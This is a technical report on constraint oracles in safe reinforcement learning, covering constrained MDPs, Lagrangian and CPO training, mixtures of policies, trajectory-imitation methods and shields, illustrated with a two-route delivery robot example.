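# Constraint oracles in reinforcement learning: training safe policies with a judge of what is allowed

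## What a constraint oracle is and what it can be asked

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. At each step the machine, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that measures progress on its task. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Training changes the policy to maximize the total reward over a run, or episode. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a segment is part of a trajectory.

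Reward is often a poor way to express safety requirements. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses a vacuuming robot as its running example. The robot's reward is the amount of floor it cleans in a given time. Its owner also wants it not to roll off the staircase, run over electrical cords or suck up belongings, but the reward doesn't measure any of these. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises reward subject to a separate safety constraint. A constraint oracle judges whether that constraint holds, and the training algorithm treats its answers as authoritative. The oracle can be a line of code that compares a torque with a limit, or a person watching a screen.

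The algorithm treats the oracle's answers as authoritative and has no other source to check them against. A guarantee proved for the algorithm therefore concerns the constraint as the oracle reports it, and it holds for the constraint that people care about only as far as those reports are correct.

### Reward, cost and budget

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit it to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and describe it as the prevalent formalism in the field. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.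 The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a), which measures constraint violation, and a budget d, the most cost that may accumulate. The task is to find the policy π that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

The sums run over the steps t of a trajectory. E is the expected value, the average over all trajectories that the policy and random events in the environment can produce. A policy that meets the inequality is feasible, and the problem has a solution only if at least one feasible policy exists. A designer can add more costs, each with its own budget. Often the cost is 1 for entering a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, so without discounting, its expected total is the average number of violations per trajectory.

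A designer could instead subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and train on the difference. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that someone then has to tune the multiple, and that no particular value guarantees that the constraint holds. In a CMDP, the designer states the limit on cost, and the algorithm can search for the matching multiple, called the Lagrange multiplier.

An invented example of a delivery robot with two routes illustrates the formula. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and crosses a forbidden zone once. The slow route earns 6 and never crosses it. The budget is an average of 0.25 crossings per run, with no discounting. If the robot takes the fast route in a fraction p of its runs, its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p and its expected cost is p. The budget caps p at 0.25, so the optimal feasible policy has an expected reward of 7 and still sends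 the robot through the forbidden zone in a quarter of its runs.

No policy that always takes the same route does as well, since always driving fast breaks the budget and always driving slowly earns 6. Kushwaha and colleagues report Altman's result that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that does not change over time but may have to choose actions at random. They mention randomness in connection with several constraints at once, but the robot needs it even with one.

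### Two meanings of "oracle"

Theoretical papers also use "oracle" in a different sense, to mean a solver that an algorithm calls as a subroutine and whose inner workings are left out of the proof. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026), for example, an agent practises on many related tasks in simulation so that it can learn a new one quickly in the real world. The practice phase uses three oracles. A "CMDP check oracle" tests whether two decision problems lie within a given distance of each other. An "optimal policy oracle" takes one problem and returns a nearly optimal policy that breaks the constraint by at most a small margin. A "simultaneously feasible policy oracle" takes a collection of problems and returns one policy that satisfies the constraints of all of them.

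None of these determines whether behaviour is permissible. Ni and Kamgarpour also call their simulator an oracle. It returns the next state, the reward and the constraint value for any state and action. This is closer, because the constraint value partly indicates whether behaviour is allowed, but the simulator models the whole environment. Bennett and colleagues also use a solver, an off-the-shelf learning algorithm that they treat as a black box, but they reserve the word "oracle" for the source of safety labels, as this report does.

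### Four choices in building one

#### What the oracle judges

The smallest thing an oracle can judge is one action in one state. Bennett and colleagues use an oracle of this kind, whose answers show exactly which step was at fault. To judge single actions well, however, an oracle must identify the states from which the agent can still avoid a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before it reaches the edge, so an oracle that rejects only the action that sends it over does so too late.

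Experimenters can choose problems where the overseer needs little skill at the task. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee agents learning Atari games. They counted as catastrophes only outcomes that the agent could avoid by changing course just beforehand, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often happens hundreds of frames earlier.

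A whole trajectory is easier to judge, since the outcome is already known. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, argue for judging whole trajectories. Methods that turn the budget into a separate limit at each state have to estimate the cost of unfinished trajectories, and errors in those estimates make the policy too conservative or too risky. Their oracle marks a trajectory as good if its reward reaches a threshold and its total cost stays within the maximum, and as bad if its reward is too low or its cost too high. The agent then learns to imitate the good trajectories and avoid the bad ones. They also consider the case where the cost is unknown and the oracle only identifies which trajectories violate the constraint. They show that a policy is feasible if it gives every violating trajectory zero probability, but concede that randomness in the environment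 may mean no such policy exists.

That recipe is stricter than the original problem when applied to the two-route robot. The oracle marks every fast run as bad because one crossing exceeds 0.25, so the robot ends up always taking the slow route, with a reward of 6. It loses the extra unit of reward because the oracle holds each run to a limit that the designer set for the average. A single verdict on a run of a thousand steps also leaves the algorithm to work out which steps caused it. Judging short segments narrows the search to a few steps, but a violation that builds up slowly over the run may look harmless in every segment.

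#### What the oracle returns

The natural answer for a person to give is a single bit, safe or unsafe. A robot's owner can say that it should not have gone so near the stairs, but would struggle to put a number on how unsafe it was. Bennett and colleagues design their method around binary answers for this reason, and they acknowledge the drawback. In their example, the state varies along one line and the safety function is known to be linear. Binary labels produce a cluster of safe points and a cluster of unsafe points, and the boundary could lie anywhere between them. With numeric readings, even noisy ones, the learner can fit a line and find where it crosses zero, which leaves only a narrow band of uncertainty. If a sensor measures the distance to the stairs, it is therefore better for the oracle to return that distance than a label of safe or unsafe.

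An oracle can also return an action. In the Atari experiments, the human who blocked a catastrophic action sent a safe one to the game in its place. Alshiekh and colleagues use a shield, a component between the agent and the environment, which either gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or corrects its choice if that choice is unsafe. These methods require more than a veto, because the oracle must be able to identify a safe action. But if the oracle can only veto, the agent may be left with no action it can take. Bennett and colleagues address this by assuming that the agent starts with one policy known to be safe, which for the cleaning robot could be to stand still.

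#### When the oracle answers

In the textbook CMDP, the agent receives the cost together with the reward, only after it has acted. An oracle that answers before the action can prevent the harm, which is a very strong reason to prefer it wherever a single violation is intolerable.

When the oracle is a person, speed becomes a problem. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down so that the overseer, who watched every frame for four and a half hours, could keep up. They exclude real-world tasks that are fast by nature, and they consider it infeasible for a human to watch an agent for 100 million steps. Slowing the environment does not always help, because learning may then take too long.

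Bennett and colleagues instead have the algorithm question the oracle between episodes, after the agent has acted in real time. The algorithm can ask about actions the agent might take, including ones it did not take, but only in states the agent has already met. In many applications a state is something like a camera image, and nobody can list all possible images in advance. An oracle of this kind is convenient for the person answering, but it cannot stop an unsafe action, so the algorithm has to avoid any action whose safety the labels so far leave open.

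#### Who stands behind it

When a constraint limits a measured quantity, a program is the sensible choice of oracle. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples such as the torque in a robot's joint, the dose in radiotherapy, and the voltage on a power line. Such a check is fast, takes little compute, and always gives the same answer for the same measurement. Saunders and colleagues object that hand-written checks do not scale to complex domains, where there are too many kinds of accident for a programmer to foresee.

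A formal model can express more. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield from a specification in temporal logic (a formal language for claims about what must hold always, next or eventually) and a simplified, finite model of the environment. The specification can cover sequences of events, such as a rule that an open valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield uses the model to look ahead, as it must in the case of the car near the cliff. Its answers are reliable only if the model is conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment can do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, singles out tasks with a lot of physical contact, such as handling objects, as ones where a faithful model is hard to build.

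A person can act as a constraint oracle without a written definition of what is allowed. Saunders and colleagues don't formally define "catastrophic" and instead count an action as catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. The drawback is the labour this takes, but a classifier trained on the person's decisions can answer at machine speed. Such a classifier is a learned oracle, meaning a constraint oracle that is a model fitted to labels, preferences or demonstrations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost function and the threshold as unknowns to be learned. A learned oracle makes mistakes, and the training algorithm treats them the same as correct answers.

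These choices affect one another, and in practice many of them depend on who or what gives the verdicts. An oracle can judge a whole trajectory before the agent acts only if a model predicts the rest of the run. If a person must answer before every action, the environment cannot be fast, and the person is unlikely to have time to give a numerical answer.

### Three promises under the name of safety

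Calling an algorithm safe can mean that the final policy keeps its average cost within the budget, that the final policy never violates the constraint, or that no violation occurs during training. People often confuse these guarantees, and an algorithm can meet one while failing another.

The CMDP limits violations only on average. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) notes that this permits violations in every trajectory, provided the amount stays under the threshold. The paper considers this often unsuitable for safety-critical uses such as driving, where one collision is already too many. With a budget of one crossing per run, the two-route robot would take the fast route every time, and its policy would be feasible even though every run included a violation. *Physical AI* makes the same point about individual trajectories.

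Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of at least one violation in a run is never greater than the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.25 crossings therefore means that at most one run in four contains a violation, and the two-route robot is exactly at this limit. A policy that crosses the zone a hundred times in one run out of four hundred also averages 0.25 crossings, so the budget treats it the same as the robot's policy, even though 399 of its 400 runs are without a violation.

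Chen and colleagues prefer to constrain the probability directly. They call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state of the trajectory lies in the safe set. A constraint on the average can also guarantee this if it is tight enough. For a trajectory of T + 1 states, an expected share of safe states of at least 1 − δ/(T + 1) is sufficient. With 100 states and δ = 0.01, at most one state in ten thousand may be unsafe on average. This condition is not necessary, however. A policy that spends one run in two hundred entirely outside the safe set, and every other run entirely inside it, is 0.99-safe, yet its expected share of unsafe states is fifty times the limit. The averaged constraint therefore rules out some policies that the probabilistic one allows, so the best reward available under it can be lower.

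A guarantee that the final policy never violates the constraint is stronger still. The strictest of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare requires the cost to stay under its limit at every step with probability one. When costs cannot be negative, a budget of zero has the same effect, because the average cost is zero only if violations have probability zero. With a zero budget, the two-route robot always drives slowly and earns 6, so ruling out violations lowers its reward by one unit. In an environment with enough randomness, there may be no policy that never violates the constraint. Chen and colleagues call a guarantee for every possible trajectory ambitious and settle for one that holds with high probability.

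Neither kind of promise about the final policy covers behavior during training. A robot that learns purely by trial has to drive through the forbidden zone to discover that the fast route earns 10, and it may cross the zone dozens of times before settling on the slow route for good. Saunders and colleagues define a safe agent as one that never takes a catastrophic action during training. Violations may not matter in a simulator, and Ni and Kamgarpour allow them there and forbid them only in the real-world phase.

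A table by Wachi and colleagues of the theoretical guarantees of published algorithms shows that a method can be guaranteed safe during training or after convergence without the other guarantee. Several methods for the average-cost problem have a safety guarantee only after convergence. Some offline methods, which learn from recorded data, are safe during training because they never interact with the environment, but the table lists no guarantee for their final policies. The best-known methods, including constrained policy optimisation and the standard Lagrangian baselines, are listed with neither guarantee. According to *Physical AI*, constrained policy optimisation stays close to the constraint in theory, but practical implementations rely on approximations.

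Even "safe during training" has a weaker and a stronger meaning. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise methods that become safe only at convergence and require the policy of every training episode to keep its expected cost within the budget. Ni and Kamgarpour similarly define safe exploration as a sequence of policies that are all feasible. Both conditions concern averages, so the two-route robot could satisfy them throughout training and still cross the forbidden zone in a quarter of its training runs. Bennett and colleagues require every action in every training episode to be safe according to the oracle, and list the safety of the returned policy as a separate requirement.

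The separation makes sense because an agent may not learn to avoid unsafe actions itself if a mechanism catches all of them during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) therefore gives one guarantee for training, with its intervention mechanism in place, and another for deployment, after the mechanism is removed.

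## Training a policy on the oracle's labels

When an oracle only judges, the agent completes its runs even if it violates constraints, and the oracle labels the runs afterwards. The training algorithm then changes the policy to make violations rarer. It usually assigns a cost of 1 to each step labelled unsafe and treats the task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

### The Lagrangian loop

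The best-known method adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ, the price per unit of cost, while the policy trains. Its standard version is PPO-Lagrangian, which builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. One round goes as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. The oracle labels the steps, and the algorithm adds up the reward and the cost of each run.
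3. For each action taken, the algorithm estimates how much more reward and how much more cost it leads to than the policy's average from that state.
4. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its extra reward minus λ times its extra cost is positive, and less likely if it is negative.
5. The algorithm compares the average cost C of the batch with the budget d, and replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a step size.

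λ therefore rises while the policy exceeds its cost limit and falls while the policy stays below it. The maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for violations. As Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, reward minus λ times cost is itself a reward as long as λ stays fixed, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can update the policy.

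The training loop adjusts the policy until the cost reported by the oracle meets the budget, whatever the true cost is. The two-route robot earns 10 on a fast route that crosses the forbidden zone once and 6 on a slow route that never crosses it, and its budget is 0.25 crossings per run. If the oracle misses half of the crossings, the reported cost meets the budget when the robot takes the fast route in half of its runs, twice as often as the designer allows. The training curves don't show these extra crossings. False positives make the robot too cautious. If the oracle wrongly marks a quarter of the slow runs as crossings, the robot uses up its budget even when it always takes the slow route, so it can never take the fast one.

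### Why the policy keeps switching

Even with a correct oracle, no fixed penalty λ favours the right mix of fast and slow runs. After the penalty, a fast run earns 10 − λ and a slow run earns 6. If λ is below 4, the best policy is always fast, which breaks the budget. If λ is above 4, the best policy is always slow and earns 6, although a feasible policy could earn 7 by driving fast a quarter of the time. If λ is exactly 4, every mix earns the same penalised reward, so the penalised reward doesn't favour that one.

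Suppose λ starts at 0.1, the step size is 1, and the robot adopts the best policy for the current λ in every round. Each round of fast driving exceeds the crossing limit by 0.75, and each round of slow driving falls below it by 0.25. The robot drives fast for six rounds, while λ climbs to 4.6. It then drives slowly for three rounds, while λ falls to 3.85, and fast for one, which returns λ to 4.6. This four-round cycle then repeats. Over a full cycle, the robot averages 0.25 crossings and a reward of 7, which is the optimum. But if training stops and only the latest policy is kept, the robot will either cross on every run or never cross.

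Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general problem. In their example, an agent moves between three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and otherwise as much time as possible in the third. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each region is optimal, but no fixed set of weights leads a learner to that policy. Depending on the weights, the agent shuttles in and out of the third region, stays in one of the others for good, or faces a tie among all policies. They expect such ties to be widespread. An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, while a constrained one often needs randomness. At the right multiplier, a policy that randomises can therefore be optimal only if it ties with one that does not.

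They also prove that the loop works as a whole if costs are bounded, some policy meets the constraints with room to spare, and the estimates are right on average. Under these conditions, an agent that keeps acting while λ keeps changing meets its constraints in the long run with probability one, and its reward falls short of the optimum by an amount proportional to the step size. In general, though, one cannot stop at some round and claim that the current policy is close to optimal.

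Their remedy is to make the multiplier λ an input to the policy. The agent learns how to behave for every value of λ. After deployment, the algorithm keeps updating λ, which changes the agent's behaviour. The multiplier then tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. In a test where the agent had to monitor four regions for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. For a safety constraint, the drawback is that the oracle has to keep labelling after training ends, because the updates to λ depend on its labels. The method also suits only agents that act for long enough for an average to be meaningful.

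Real training swings more widely than the robot example because a neural network cannot change its policy in one round. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a standard version of the loop on the three-region problem, the multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 episodes, and the policy changed at about 390,000. During the delay, λ kept growing and the violations grew with it. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same lag, and the oscillation and overshoot it causes, as a persistent weakness of Lagrangian training. The oscillation appears on a plot as a cost curve that swings above and below the budget. Averaging the curve over several training runs can hide the oscillation, because runs that swing at different times cancel out.

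### What the zero duality gap guarantees

The theory behind the loop uses D(λ), the highest value of reward − λ(cost − budget) that any policy reaches for a given λ. D(λ) is never lower than the best feasible reward, because cost − budget is zero or negative for a feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes D(λ), and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best feasible reward. For the robot, D(λ) is 10 − 0.75λ up to λ = 4 and 6 + 0.25λ beyond it. Its minimum is 7, which is also the best feasible reward, so the gap is zero.

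Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general if rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the policy can be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The result is not obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and without concavity a gap is normal. In their proof, they describe a policy by how often it produces each pair of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, and for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies are a weighted average of theirs. There is therefore always a compromise between a high-cost policy and a low-cost one, as there is for the robot.

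The condition on the policy is the hardest to meet in practice. If the robot could not randomise, its best feasible reward would be 6 but the lowest D(λ) would still be 7, a gap of 1. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures the network's error in copying an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies ε by 100. The researchers concede that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, and so cannot copy arbitrary policies. Such a network cannot, for example, steer left of an obstacle half the time and right of it the other half, because its distribution has a single peak, in the middle.

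The convergence proof by Paternain and colleagues also assumes that the learner comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for every λ it meets. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every round is computationally intractable. The experiment by Paternain and colleagues is small enough to avoid this difficulty. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and must avoid the unsafe one with 99 per cent probability. With an exact solver in each round the gap practically vanished, and with a single approximate step per round it shrank more slowly, towards a neighbourhood of zero. In both cases the agent learned to take the safe bridge. When the policy had to treat whole blocks of the grid alike, the gap grew, and with very large blocks the agent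 could not learn the task at all.

The theorem also assumes that the environment follows one fixed set of probabilities. *Robust* methods instead plan for the worst case within a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one transition probability is known only to lie between two values. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the two values are equal. A designer who trains a policy in simulation and wants it to still satisfy the constraint on a real machine therefore cannot rely on a multiplier to find the best policy.

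### Returning a mixture of policies

If no single round produces the right policy, an algorithm can return a mixture of the policies from all rounds. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) does this for learning from recorded data. In each round, an ordinary solver finds the best policy for the current multiplier, and an online learning algorithm then updates the multiplier. At the start of every run, the agent draws one of the stored policies at random and follows it to the end. To decide when to stop training, the algorithm compares the average policy's value under the least favourable multiplier with the best policy's value under the average multiplier. Training stops when the two values are close, because little can then be gained by changing either the policy or the multiplier.

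This method gets the two-route robot close to the policy that the plain loop never settles on. After 90 rounds of the training run described above, 27 of the 90 stored policies are fast, so the mixture crosses the zone in 30 per cent of runs. After 450 rounds it crosses in 26 per cent. The excess comes from the six fast rounds at the beginning. It shrinks as their share of the mixture falls, but takes many rounds to become negligible.

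*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) generalises the approach in an algorithm called APPROPO. It can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm as the solver and any "no-regret" learner to set the multiplier. A no-regret learner's average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. APPROPO also handles constraints other than a cap on a cost, as long as the set of permitted outcomes is convex. With a common choice of learner, the distance to that set shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds, each with a call to the solver. An imperfect solver adds an error that more rounds do not reduce. In experiments, APPROPO performed about as well as an established Lagrangian method.

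Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider mixtures of neural networks impractical because averaging the networks' weights does not average their behaviour, so the agent has to store the whole series. A more serious objection, for safety, is that a mixture meets its budget on average over many runs, and some of those runs follow a policy from the early rounds, when the penalty for violations was almost zero. An operator who would not deploy that policy by itself has little reason to deploy it in one run out of ninety.

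### Keeping every update near the budget

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy produced during training to satisfy the constraint. At each update, their algorithm, CPO, searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward, without carrying over a multiplier from the previous round. The policy must meet two conditions: its estimated cost must be within the budget, and it must differ from the current policy by no more than a small amount δ, measured by KL divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. The second condition defines a "trust region", which is needed because the estimates come from states that the current policy visits and become unreliable for a policy that visits different ones.

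This works well for the two-route robot. The robot starts by taking the slow route, then drives fast a little more often after each update. It stops at a quarter of its runs because the next step would exceed the budget. The estimates are exact because choosing a route more often does not change where the robot makes the choice.

In longer tasks a new policy reaches new states, and the estimates can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost after an update is at most

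d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, that comes from acting once by the new policy and then returning to the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of ε is about 1,400. Even an ε of 0.01 then allows an excess of 14, more than many budgets. This is a worst case, and training may stay far below it, but the theorem alone does not tell a designer that the policy is safe. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that keeps every policy feasible if the first one is. They set it aside because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1. Mestres and colleagues add that the approximations in the practical version of CPO may lead to violations during training.

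CPO also has difficulty when the initial policy exceeds the budget. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that CPO's update has a solution only if the trust region contains a feasible policy. If a robot starts out always driving fast and each update can change its policy only slightly, the first update cannot reach a feasible policy.

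### Recent ways to steady the training

Methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to combine the stability of CPO with a freer choice of starting policy, or to strengthen the guarantees that hold during training. One approach changes the shape of the penalty. In the Lagrangian loop, the total penalty is linear in the cost, so the robot's best policy is always at one extreme or the other.

Sun and colleagues penalise only the excess over the budget, at a fixed rate σ. For the robot the objective becomes 6 + 4p − σ · max(0, p − 0.25), where p is the share of fast runs. Any σ above 4 removes the tie and puts the maximum at p = 0.25, with a reward of 7. They prove that, in general, the penalised problem for each update has the same solution as the constrained one if σ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. For a large enough σ, an idealised form of their algorithm never increases the violation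 between updates, whatever policy it starts from, and once it reaches a feasible policy it stays feasible. But nobody knows the optimal multiplier in advance, so someone still has to choose σ. Their practical algorithm replaces the cautious update with a trust region, as CPO does, and permits some violation during training. They report that it beat its competitors in both reward and constraint satisfaction on most tasks.

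Yang and colleagues penalise the policy before it reaches the budget. They add a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows ever more steeply as the remaining margin shrinks, with a parameter τ that controls its sharpness. With τ = 10 the robot maximises 6 + 4p + 0.1 · log(0.25 − p), which puts p at 0.225 and the reward at 6.9. The robot loses 0.1 of reward but now has a single best policy, which lies inside the budget. The loss agrees with their bound on the duality gap, which is the number of constraints divided by τ, plus a term for an exploration bonus that the robot example leaves out. The barrier also removes the lag, because its slope acts as a multiplier that the algorithm computes from the current margin instead of accumulating over many rounds. The multiplier is therefore sensitive to errors in the estimated margin, and a noisy batch of labels changes it at once. In their experiments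 the method was notably stable and had far fewer violations.

Mestres and colleagues deal with that noise directly. Their algorithm is "anytime", meaning that an engineer can stop it after any update and expect a safe policy. In each round it uses a batch of episodes to estimate the cost and the direction in which the cost grows, then takes a step small enough to stay within the budget. If the batch is large enough, updating a safe policy produces another safe policy with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is now a failure rate that the designer chooses. The risk accumulates over updates, so with δ = 0.001, a hundred updates have up to a 20 per cent chance of producing an unsafe policy. Reducing δ requires few extra episodes, because the number needed grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. The size of the policy matters more, because the number of episodes needed grows slightly faster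 than the number of parameters, and a neural network has thousands of parameters or more. The paper illustrates the method on a navigation example and proves convergence only to the neighbourhood of a point where no small change helps, which need not be the best policy.

They also argue that the Lagrangian loop cannot offer this guarantee, because if λ starts below its optimal value, the policy inevitably violates the constraint until λ has risen enough, as the robot does in its first six rounds. But even the anytime guarantee limits only the expected cost.

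### Imitating the runs that the oracle marks as good

All these methods need an estimate of the cost. Hoang and colleagues do without one and train directly on verdicts about whole trajectories. Their oracle sorts runs into good and bad by reward and cost, with one reward threshold, R_G, for good runs and another, R_B, for bad ones, so a safe run with a middling reward can be neither. Their theory concerns a policy π that copies the actions in good runs and avoids those in bad runs. It maximises

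w · E_good[ Σ ln π(a|s) ] − (1 − w) · E_bad[ Σ φ(ln π(a|s)) ],

where w between 0 and 1 weighs copying against avoiding. The runs come from a starting policy. The function φ keeps its values within a finite range. Without it, the learner could improve its score without limit by pushing the probability of one bad action towards zero.

If w is above zero, the ideal solution is the starting policy with the probability of bad runs set to zero and the probabilities of the other runs scaled up in proportion. The paper's first three propositions describe the effects of removing the bad runs.

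Proposition 1 assumes a feasible starting policy and defines a trajectory as bad only if it exceeds the cost limit and earns no more than the average reward. Removing bad trajectories cannot lower the average reward, and it keeps the average cost within the limit. In the paper's example, one of the four possible trajectories has a probability of one sixth, a cost of 4 and a reward of 3. Removing it raises the expected reward from 3.5 to 3.6 and lowers the expected cost, recalculated from the listed values, from 1.83 to 1.4.

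Proposition 2 is correct that a policy that only avoids bad runs (w = 0) may earn less than the starting policy, but its claim that such a policy is feasible does not hold as stated. The two-route robot is a counterexample. Suppose it starts with the optimal mixture, which earns 7 on average. A fast run earns 10, so it is not bad by the rule of Proposition 1, even though it exceeds the limit. With no bad runs to avoid, every policy is optimal for the objective, including always driving fast.

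Proposition 3 covers other ways of choosing the bad runs. Deleting the runs with above-average cost and at most average reward makes neither average worse. If the bad runs are instead all those that violate the limit, deleting them gives a feasible result even when the starting policy is not feasible. This last case matters most for constraint oracles because it needs only labels for which runs violate the limit, not a cost function.

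Proposition 3 also depends most on the assumption that some policy gives every bad run zero probability. Chance in the environment may make this impossible. Hoang and colleagues argue, without proof, that a policy trained towards the ideal will still improve. Suppose that, in a variant of the robot example, other vehicles sometimes force the robot aside, so that the fast route leads to a crossing in half of all runs and the slow route in one run in ten. Rewards stay at 10 and 6, and the budget at 0.25. The constrained problem has a good solution, which is to take the fast route in 37.5 per cent of runs and the slow route in the rest, for an average reward of 7.5. But no policy avoids crossings altogether, so Proposition 3 does not apply.

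If a robot that drives fast in 90 per cent of its runs is trained to copy the runs without a crossing, it also copies fast runs that avoided a crossing by luck. These make up five sixths of the good runs, so the new policy drives fast 83 per cent of the time and crosses in 43 per cent of runs, barely better than the original 46 per cent. The avoidance term would lower this figure by an amount that depends on w and φ, but no proposition relates the resulting crossing rate to the budget. Hoang and colleagues found a similar problem on the two tasks where they tested this kind of copying. Imitating good runs alone gave the highest reward but broke the constraint, and adding the avoidance term led to policies that were unsafe or earned little reward.

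The paper recommends a different algorithm, SIM, which trains a classifier to distinguish the states and actions of bad runs from those of good and current runs. It then trains the policy to avoid states and actions that the classifier associates with bad runs. (The log ratio in the paper is inverted. As written, it would reward the policy for resembling the bad runs.) The classifier turns a label for a whole run into a signal for each step. SIM counts every run over the limit as bad, however high its reward, so Proposition 1's guarantee that reward will not fall does not apply. For the original two-route robot, this rule lowers the reward from 7 to 6.

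Hoang and colleagues tested SIM on six tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulations in which a small robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a block while avoiding hazards. The cost limit was 18. They first trained a policy with PPO-Lagrangian at a looser limit of 28, to get more high-reward runs, and then used SIM to improve it. Over six training runs per task, SIM had the highest average reward of the methods that kept to the limit on all six tasks. PPO-Lagrangian came second overall, ahead of CPO. PPO without a constraint usually earned more reward than SIM, but its cost was far higher, and SIM matched or beat its reward on the two pushing tasks. The paper presents these results as curves without a table, so the size of SIM's lead is hard to state.

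Part of that lead may come from the extra training in SIM's starting policy. Hoang and colleagues tested this on two tasks, using starting policies trained for 10, 20 or 30 million steps. On the car-and-button task, these policies scored 5.3, 8.9 and 14.4. SIM did best when it started from the policy trained longest, but it beat PPO-Lagrangian even when it started from the weakest.

Hoang and colleagues also tested SIM with an oracle that only reports which runs exceed the limit, on two tasks and from a starting policy trained without any constraint. SIM reached safe policies with rewards competitive with those of PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the full cost. This is encouraging for oracles that can only give a verdict, although the oracle in the test computed its verdicts from the true cost and made no mistakes. SIM also needs good runs to copy. When it started from six random policies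 on one of the pushing tasks, one never reached a high reward until the researchers let the threshold R_G adjust to what the policy could already achieve. They expect SIM to fail where the constraint is so strict that the starting policy hardly ever satisfies it.

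## Blocking unsafe actions while the policy trains

A shield blocks an unsafe action before the agent takes it, whereas labels on finished runs correct the policy only after a violation. The shield has to block the action while the agent still has a safe alternative.

### Recoverable states

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor that ends in a staircase. In each step it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves as many cells as its new speed. It falls when its distance to the stairs reaches 0. If it brakes at once from distance 4 and speed 3, it moves 2 cells, then 1, and stops at distance 1. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it reaches distance 1, where the lowest speed it can choose is 2, and it falls.

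At distance 3 and speed 3, the robot is still on the floor and has broken no rule, but it can no longer stop in time. Even with full braking, it moves 2 cells, then 1, and goes over the edge.

A state is recoverable if some sequence of actions from it can avoid every future violation. At speed v the robot needs (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop, so its state is recoverable if its distance is greater than that. An oracle that only checks whether the next move ends in a fall would let the robot keep speed 3 at distance 4, and one step later it would have to reject every action.

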